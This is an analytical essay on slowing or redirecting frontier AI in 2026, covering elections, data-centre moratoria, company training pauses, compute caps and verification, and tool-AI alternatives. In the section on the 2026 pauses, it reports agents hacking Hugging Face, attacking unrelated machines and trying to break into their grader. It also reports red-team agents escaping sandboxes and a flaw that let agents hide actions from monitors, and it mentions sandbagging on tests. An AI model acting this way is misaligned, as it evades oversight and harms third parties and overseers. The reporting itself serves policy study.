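Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI in the 2026 midterm elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares them:

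| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others | Dario Amodei, Anthropic and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. Its best-known success was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. Public First outspent it there by $15 million to $8 million, so money alone doesn't explain the result. Its biggest failure was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator, Darline Graham, lost even though a linked group, Building the Future, put $4.8 million into the race and Trump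 had won the state by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller and colleagues report that in Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many data centres, the Democrats Gina Hinojosa and Sherrod Brown used unease about the centres to help unseat Republicans. But The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that a president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran. It is unclear how many races AI decided, if any.

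Lobbying is most effective when it only has to block something. As a spokesman for Leading the Future said after the vote, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A law to stop frontier training would need those votes too, which is an advantage for companies that want to continue. But the same rule protects state AI laws, because a bill to override them would also need 60 votes. A divided Congress would probably leave federal policy roughly where it is and let the states keep legislating.

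Some politicians also accept financial support without adopting their backers' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

### The limits that states and towns have set

New York became the first state to pause large data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. Its terms are narrower than the headlines. According to National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), the state's environmental agency must stop reviewing most applications to build or expand data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts, while another agency studies their effects. The pause lasts up to a year. It doesn't apply to:

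- applications the agency had accepted as complete by 14 July
- permits from local governments
- data centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care

Existing data centres can keep operating, and companies can train any model they like in them. The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts (WXXI News, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The bill also contains permanent rules, such as a requirement for 90% renewable energy by 2040 (BTPM, 2026, *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation*). Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it. She also wants to repeal the sales-tax exemption for the largest sites.

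Texas paused grid approvals for data centres on 3 August until the state completes an audit. This could matter far more than New York's order, because Texas is at the centre of the building boom. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

Opposition has grown quickly. In March, 71% of Americans told Gallup they would oppose a data centre in their community, more than would oppose a nuclear plant, according to Fortune (2026). Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that opposition in another poll had reached 75% by August, up from roughly half of respondents a year earlier.

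These polls measure how people feel about a building near their homes. Many opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and some would accept the same building far away. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked about superintelligence directly, and 64% of respondents said that it should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for that position, but the margin is large enough that the question's wording probably doesn't explain all of it.

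Even places that depend on data centres have started to refuse them. Loudoun County in Virginia gets about 39% of its budget from 233 data-centre buildings, according to press reports collected in Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus there and planned four more buildings, then agreed in October never to build data centres on the land. The average building brings in only about 0.2% of the budget, so the county could give up four new ones with little loss of revenue, even though policy feedback seems to predict that it would accept them. It would struggle to close the 233 it has. A day after the agreement, Trump urged developers to pay residents a "dividend", which would give more people a reason to want the buildings.

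### Whether the data centres go elsewhere

Estimates differ widely on how much data center development opposition has stopped. *The Cost of Not Building Data Centers* (Quaglione, 2026) puts cancelled projects at $85 billion or more over three years but names no source. The best-known counts are in two reports from the research group Data Center Watch, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025) and *Q1 2026* (2026), and in Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's next figures. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a lower figure than Heatmap's for the third quarter of 2026.

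| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2023 to early 2025 | Blocked or delayed projects | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed projects | About $130 billion |
| Tom's Hardware | April to June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed projects | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | January to September 2026 | Projects cancelled after sustained opposition | At least $260 billion |
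| Heatmap News | July to September 2026 | The same | About $130 billion |
| McLaren | July to September 2026 | Halted investments | $64 billion |

The $85 billion figure matches none of these and looks far too low for the end of 2026. Heatmap considers its own total an undercount, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But developers often apply in several places for one data centre, so some of the cancelled projects would never have been built anyway. The totals also cover spending that companies would have spread over years, so they should not be subtracted from one year's capital spending.

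The 25 data centre projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. S&P Global expected data centres' demand for grid power to rise by 28% in 2026, or about 18 gigawatts, to 82.3 gigawatts. The cancelled projects equalled about a quarter of that increase, and cancellations later sped up.

New York's pause on new data centres will mostly move construction elsewhere. In February the state had 148 data centres and only six more in planning, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026), and the state's technology lobby immediately warned that companies would invest in other places. Moving gets harder as more places object. Data Center Watch has counted opposition groups in every state except Hawaii, and The News International's *Data centre backlash hits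 $42bn of Europe projects* describes similar resistance in Europe and South Korea. Developers that are refused a grid connection can build their own gas plants, as several already do, but that costs money and angers neighbours further.

If opponents stop ten gigawatts of capacity that would have opened in 2028, and developers build eight of them in other states two years later, the United States will be ten gigawatts short for two years and two gigawatts short after that. The present opposition seems most likely to have a similar effect, delaying most of the capacity and permanently preventing some. If Texas keeps its pause for years and other large states copy it, the permanent loss could be much bigger.

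A shortage of computing capacity would not necessarily slow frontier training, though. If a company uses 40% of its computing power to develop models and loses a fifth of the total, it can give customers less and keep the same amount for development. Alphabet already says that AGI research gets computing power first. A company that needs revenue from customers next quarter would find it harder to put research ahead of them.

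## Whether AI development can be paused

New York's pause on data centres doesn't restrict the training of models. A pause that could delay AGI would have to halt some or all frontier training, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory stopped. In 2026 the two leading companies did halt parts of their work several times.

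### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to break into the program that graded them. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next flagship model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI halted some training in response, and more halts followed.

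| Company and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | More than two weeks | New safety and security requirements |
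| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | Repairs, after a test in which AI agents tried to escape |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended | No end reported by 30 November |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January | Will end when Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |

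Anthropic had also paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the first halts caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments when the large run restarted, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

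OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume training after its September halt. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents attack its new defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted. In a separate review, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

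Anthropic's delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. Pretraining, in which a language model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data, is the longest and most expensive stage of building one. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

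Outsiders have little way to check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see training begin. The company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, even this critic believes Anthropic did postpone something.

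*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind the pause, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

These halts are good evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks after a scare, fix specific problems and start again, but not that it could stop for years, because its competitors would not necessarily wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second round of halts began. Anthropic evidently didn't hold back its products to let OpenAI catch up, though the release doesn't show what Anthropic was training that week.

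Anthropic's safety policy used to commit it to pausing training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Nine months later Anthropic delayed training anyway, but competitors can't rely on that delay because Anthropic can end it at any time.

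### Proposals to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asks the whole industry to slow down. The essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and uses the same phrase for its goal. He gives two reasons: AI had started to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

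He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models are far more informative, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
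3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this lets others watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down. Under the second step, competitors who agree to hold back their products may violate antitrust law, so Amodei wants an exemption from the government. The options under the third step range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement in between.

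The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay within two days. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the slowdown wouldn't happen, because the US and Chinese governments have more power than the companies.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, argues in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026) that the motives behind the proposed slowdown mix sincere worry with self-interest and elitism. In his view, people evolved to serve both themselves and their group, and they deceive themselves about how well they balance the two. An executive may therefore be honest about his reasons and still be wrong about them. Goertzel accepts that this applies to himself too,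 and he has his own AGI project to promote.

He is probably right that the motives are mixed, but that is weak evidence of whether the plan would work. A better test is whether Anthropic makes sacrifices that its competitors don't. As of September it had made few. By the end of November it had postponed pretraining, moved engineers to safety work and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one.

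UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait removes about 8% of the time each model could work on its successor, while a wait of 60 to 90 days removes between a third and a half. The slowdown would be smaller than that, because the previous model could keep working during the wait. Anthropic's rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

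In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would combine the waiting period with risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and powers to pace the frontier. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not reach advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build AI safely.

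In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Dario Amodei would want an indefinite pause if it covered everyone. Fear of authoritarian states is a reason not to pause alone, but if Amodei would also reject a pause that bound China, he is relying on the benefits of AI and on his belief that it can be safe, which Mowshowitz thinks he has hardly argued for. Mowshowitz adds that evaluators haven't received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

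### What Washington has done

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, companies are asked to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and set up a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those terms slows training.

Four days earlier, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a dialogue on the technology, with another exchange planned by November. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack. It doesn't limit what either country builds, but it gives officials who might one day negotiate limits a starting point.

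Sanders and Casar's bill is the most ambitious proposal in Congress. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The definition in their summary is broader because it includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance. Under the narrower definition, AGI that only matched people might escape the ban on superintelligence, though not the temporary pause on advanced development. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

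Some people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Common Dreams reports that after the midterms, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to pass it. Supporters would still need 60 votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto.

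Amodei's own proposals are more likely to attract a majority. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI models to aircraft and asks for a government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. That would let officials stop a particular model, but companies could keep training others. The New Indian Express raises the objection that an industry often ends up controlling its regulators. This is a reasonable worry about licensing and audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It is less convincing about a waiting period for frontier models, which would mostly restrict the leading companies.

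### What an enforced pause requires

A government that wanted to enforce a pause would have few organisations to watch, which is a big advantage. Borretti points out in *On Inevitability* that nuclear weapons were harder to contain because there were more countries to watch. Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb at some stage, and even impoverished North Korea built one. He also claims that the leading AI companies have little political power to resist regulation, which is hard to believe after an election in which AI groups on both sides spent over $110 million.

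A law can limit either the compute used to train a model or the model's capabilities. Capabilities are what matter, but developers learn them only after training, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test. Compute is a cruder measure, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty that relies mainly on limiting compute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the proposed cap. The House version of Sanders and Casar's bill sets its threshold at 10²⁵, ten times MIRI's cap.

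Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Governments could therefore track new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to track, because companies have already spread them across many countries and smugglers have moved some.

MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year, so a cluster just under the registration threshold would need about five years to reach the treaty's cap.

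**Monitoring of large sites.** On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 80,000 H100s for a year. With cooling, they would draw around 110 megawatts, which is difficult to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But a run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 800 chips, which would draw about one megawatt and fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

Inspectors also have to find out what the chips are doing, which they can't tell from outside the building. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check:

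1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of part of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, compare their records with the log, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the log is genuine.

Random checks work well against large violations. If a country has a million chips and cheats with 80,000 of them, 50 randomly chosen chips will include at least one of the cheating ones with probability

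1 − 0.92⁵⁰ ≈ 98%.

If it cheats with only 800, inspectors need to check about 3,700 chips for a 95% chance of catching it. They also have to know where all the chips are. If they lost track of 2% of five million chips, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations within a year.

Reinforcement learning makes violations of a pause harder to detect, because much of its computing work resembles serving customers. New methods also let developers train one model across several sites with less communication between them, so a developer violating a pause may not need a single very large data center.

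**Checks between states.** The United States and China wouldn't take each other's word that they had slowed or paused AI development. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, which limited missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but they can't measure how fast AI improves itself.

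METR has come closest to measuring that rate. Its estimate for Anthropic ranges from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which is far too imprecise for enforcing a treaty that allowed, say, a 1.5-fold speed-up. A limit on training runs would be much easier to check.

Countries have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors worked outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development. But many of the devices don't exist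 yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them, so a pause that began next month would have to rely on inspectors, informants and spies.

Prison sentences could deter American executives, who have a lot to lose and few other places to find 80,000 chips, but they won't deter a foreign government. Countries could cut off a violator's chip supply or impose sanctions, and the MIRI draft also provides for stronger measures against states that try to build superintelligence anyway. These threats might prevent cheating, but they could also start the war the treaty was meant to help avoid.

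### How long a cap on compute would hold

Even a perfectly enforced cap gets weaker over time, because better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute. Suppose a dangerous model would need 100 times the permitted amount today, and algorithms improve g-fold each year. After t years the model needs 100 / gᵗ times the permitted amount, so the cap stops working after

ln(100) / ln(g) years.

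The estimate of effective compute given earlier puts g at about 3. If METR's doubling at Anthropic came entirely from better algorithms, a year would bring two years' worth of progress and g would be 9. The other two rates in the table are illustrative.

| Yearly gain from algorithms (g) | Dangerous model needs 100 times the cap | Same, with algorithmic progress at half speed | Dangerous model needs 1,000 times the cap |
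|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 9 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years |

DeepSeek has already provided an example with V3, a model it released in December 2024. V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. The two releases were 21 months apart, which implies that training efficiency rose almost threefold a year, even before counting V3's better scores. If DeepSeek learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, part of the gain came from copying. Copying mostly helps a developer catch up with existing models, so it is less of a threat to a cap meant to prevent much more capable ones.

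A government could lower the cap each year to compensate. At g = 3, a cap that started at 10²⁵ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²² after five years. Three or four H100s can do that much computation in a year, and no government could supervise every machine of that size. A compute cap can therefore delay superintelligence by years, but it probably can't prevent it permanently.

The cap might cause a longer delay than the simple formula implies, because it would also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some ideas show their benefits only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help larger models more, above all the switch to transformers. Small models had improved far more slowly. If that pattern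 continues, a ban on large models would remove much of the benefit of new algorithms. It would also stop companies from training better AI research assistants.

Some effects would limit the slowdown. Researchers who can't build bigger models have a stronger reason to make small ones efficient. They could also keep using the models that companies already have, unless the law restricted that too. Nobody has observed a cap of this kind, so it is hard to say how much g would fall, but progress at half speed seems more plausible than no change.

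The MIRI draft also bans research that would make the cap easier to evade. This addresses the weakness directly, but it is the hardest part to enforce because new algorithms are much harder for inspectors to find than chips. It would also give governments power over what scientists may study and publish, which many people who want to slow AI down would not support.

### Unused chips and work that moves abroad

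Some people object that a pause would end in a sudden jump in progress. Factories would keep producing chips and researchers would keep having ideas, and companies would combine them all at once when the pause ended. At the growth rates given earlier, spending and better hardware multiply the available compute by 3.75 a year, so after a three-year pause companies could have about 53 times as much as when it began. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would rise more than a thousandfold.

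This danger is real, because a company that moves to a thousand times the effective compute in one step gets fewer warnings than one that moves there gradually. But it doesn't show that the pause would bring AGI sooner. At the end of the three years, companies would have at most the compute they would have had anyway, without the experience of training the models in between. They would still have to run the experiments and train the new models, which takes months.

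The jump would probably also be smaller than the calculation suggests. Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, and they would order fewer if they couldn't train those models. If spending stayed level and only the hardware improved, compute would grow about 3.4-fold in three years instead of 53-fold. Companies would also use many of the chips to serve customers, and older chips would wear out. A government could limit the remaining jump by raising the cap in stages. If it allowed a fourfold increase each year, companies would need almost three years to use a 53-fold increase in compute.

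Another objection is that the work would move abroad. This is a strong argument against local restrictions on data centres, but a cap on training can apply to a company wherever it operates. Congress could extend the cap to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and the government already uses export controls to restrict what foreign buyers do with American chips. Researchers can move to Abu Dhabi or Singapore quite easily, but they would need tens of thousands of chips to continue the work there.

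China is the exception, because it has its own companies, engineers and chip factories. A complete American halt could therefore last only about as long as the American lead, or seven months on the estimate used earlier. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is more secure than Amodei does, especially because a country that has caught up with the frontier still has to show that it can advance the frontier itself. That is plausible, since Chinese companies have learned a lot from American models, but nobody has tested it.

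Will Fithian, a University of California statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants American companies to stop training frontier models immediately, with negotiations with China taking place during the pause. An American lead of seven months would give negotiators very little time. The United States and the Soviet Union took about two and a half years to agree on the first SALT treaty, even though they already had satellites that could check compliance. Diplomats would have a better chance if they settled the terms and engineers tested the monitoring equipment before anyone stopped training.

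## Whether development can be redirected

Redirection is probably easier to keep in force than a pause, because it steers AI companies towards other kinds of AI that they can sell instead of making them stop. But it fails if customers and researchers go back to general autonomous systems as soon as the pressure ends.

### Giving up autonomy or generality

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, rates AI systems on autonomy (how far a system acts without a person), generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). He wants governments to ban systems that rank very high on all three, and to regulate other systems more strictly the closer they come to that combination.

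This would leave a lot for companies to build. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that answers expert questions in every field can be general and capable but passive, and a personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are modest. Aguirre calls such systems "Tool AI". To the extent that a tool acts on its own, he would require its developer to estimate how likely it is to exceed its limits and justify that estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. He counts a system as "full" AGI only if it matches top experts, so his rule could permit, under strict licences, some systems that other definitions already count as AGI.

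Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would come later, which he considers a real loss. He thinks people would otherwise lose surprisingly little, because they have barely begun to use existing AI and because the world already has millions of scientists who could use better tools.

No government has adopted his rule, though Britain's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for work on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. The rule has become harder to adopt since he proposed it in March 2025. By late 2026, agents wrote most of Anthropic's production code, so a strict version might take popular products off the market.

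### A predictor with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner in Montreal, wants to remove goals from AI altogether. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and doesn't act on the world. It could be highly general and intelligent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

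1. Software relabels the training data. The sentence "this bridge is safe" becomes a record that a particular engineer said so on a particular date. Only measurements, proofs and the like count as facts.
2. A neural network learns from this fixed dataset to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Nobody rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer, so training gives it no reason to manipulate people.
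3. Separate code decides whether to release each answer. It asks the network how likely serious harm is if the system answers (p₁) and if it stays silent (p₀), and withholds the answer if

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α,

where α is the increase in risk that the operator will accept. If answering raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the left side is about 2.3, so a system with α set at 1 stays silent.

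The network could still be dangerous if it underestimated harm. Bengio and Richardson's team argue that a serious disaster would require it to do so in a coordinated way across many answers. Very few of the networks that training could produce would do this, and training doesn't favour them. Suppose a disaster requires 20 particular answers to be wrong, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong. The chance of all 20 being wrong is 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if a single cause produces them all. The proof therefore depends on assumptions about training, and it doesn't cover human misuse or mistakes caused by missing data.

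The paper also sets requirements for the relabelling software without saying how to build it. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the system, calls the argument a formal case, not an absolute guarantee, in its summary *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Its *Research* page lists theory and experiments on existing open models, but no trained Scientist AI.

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million from backers that included the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany for researchers and computing power. The four biggest builders of data centres spend that much on capital projects in about two hours. Bengio says a Scientist AI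 must be at least as smart as the agents it supervises, and that training one would take resources on the scale of those used for today's frontier models.

It is also unclear how much LawZero would redirect development if it succeeded. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. Safer agents would be easier to sell, so the guardrail could speed up their adoption. Bengio's 2025 paper lists helping to build superintelligence more safely among the uses of a Scientist AI.

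### Specialised science and protective technology

Specialised scientific systems have the best record of the alternatives. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Aguirre estimates that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting system alongside its physics-based one. Companies and governments already pay for such systems, including through the Genesis Mission.

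A country that relied on specialised systems would have to do without a single product that can work across fields. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but it can't write a grant application or decide which disease to study. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, and Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it had no other abilities.

Another approach changes the order in which technologies arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, a policy now known as differential technology development. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues described three kinds of protective technology: those that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it, and those that replace it. For AI, protective technologies could include better monitoring of agents, software that repairs security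 flaws, or a system like the Scientist AI. A government that only funds protective technology gives up little besides money, but one that also slows the dangerous technology gives up some of that technology's benefits, at least for a time.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested AI for cyber defence in a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems found 54 of 70 security flaws the organisers planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. But the teams built these systems on general language models from the leading AI companies. Attackers can use the same skills to find flaws, and defenders gain only if somebody installs the repairs in time. Protection may therefore be hard to develop much earlier than the threat.

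### A tool still needs a person

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think plans to favour tools over agents will fail. In their example, a vacuum cleaner makes a human cleaner faster, but someone must still be in the room. A factory could make a thousand humanoid robots that clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They accept that AI will mostly assist people for a while, but they expect systems that fully replace workers to outcompete those that assist them eventually.

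The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents should also become more capable than tools because they can choose what to look up, try or practise.

The cleaning example is weaker than it looks. A robot vacuum already cleans a floor with nobody present, and it can't do anything else. Customers evidently value autonomy, but Aguirre's rule would allow a narrow autonomous machine. Mechanize could reply that one general robot is cheaper to develop than a hundred specialised ones. Language models provide some evidence for this. Bloomberg trained a model for finance in 2023, and other researchers soon found that GPT-4 did better on several financial tests.

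The value of removing the person depends on the cost of mistakes. Let h be the cost of a person's time per task, e the extra share of tasks that go wrong when nobody checks, and L the loss from each failure. If other costs are equal, the tool is cheaper when

h < e × L.

If having a person check an AI agent's work on a contract costs $20 and a bad contract costs $2,000, checking saves money only when it prevents failures in more than 1% of contracts. If it prevents them in only 0.2%, skipping the check adds an expected loss of $4 per contract, which is less than the $20 saved.

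The Swedish payments company Klarna seems to have faced this trade-off. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff, but in 2025 it began hiring people again because quality had suffered. If agents become more reliable, companies weighing the same trade-off could choose them over people, so Mechanize's prediction is most convincing for routine work where mistakes do little harm.

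### Drago's reply and what customers buy

Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, answers Mechanize with the example of renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for years before either could compete with coal, and growing production then brought costs down. Drago thinks tools that assist people could develop in a similar way. There are more individual users than companies that want to replace their staff, so developers could get feedback and improve their tools faster. He also expects people whose jobs are at risk to pay for tools that keep them competitive.

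Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. His time limit is still plausible. If automation takes away many people's incomes, they can no longer pay for tools, so support has to come before that happens.

His argument about learning is weaker, because tools and agents often run on the same models. A better model improves both, whereas a cheaper solar panel doesn't improve a coal plant. His case for tools also relied partly on how poorly agents performed in 2025, and they have improved a lot since.

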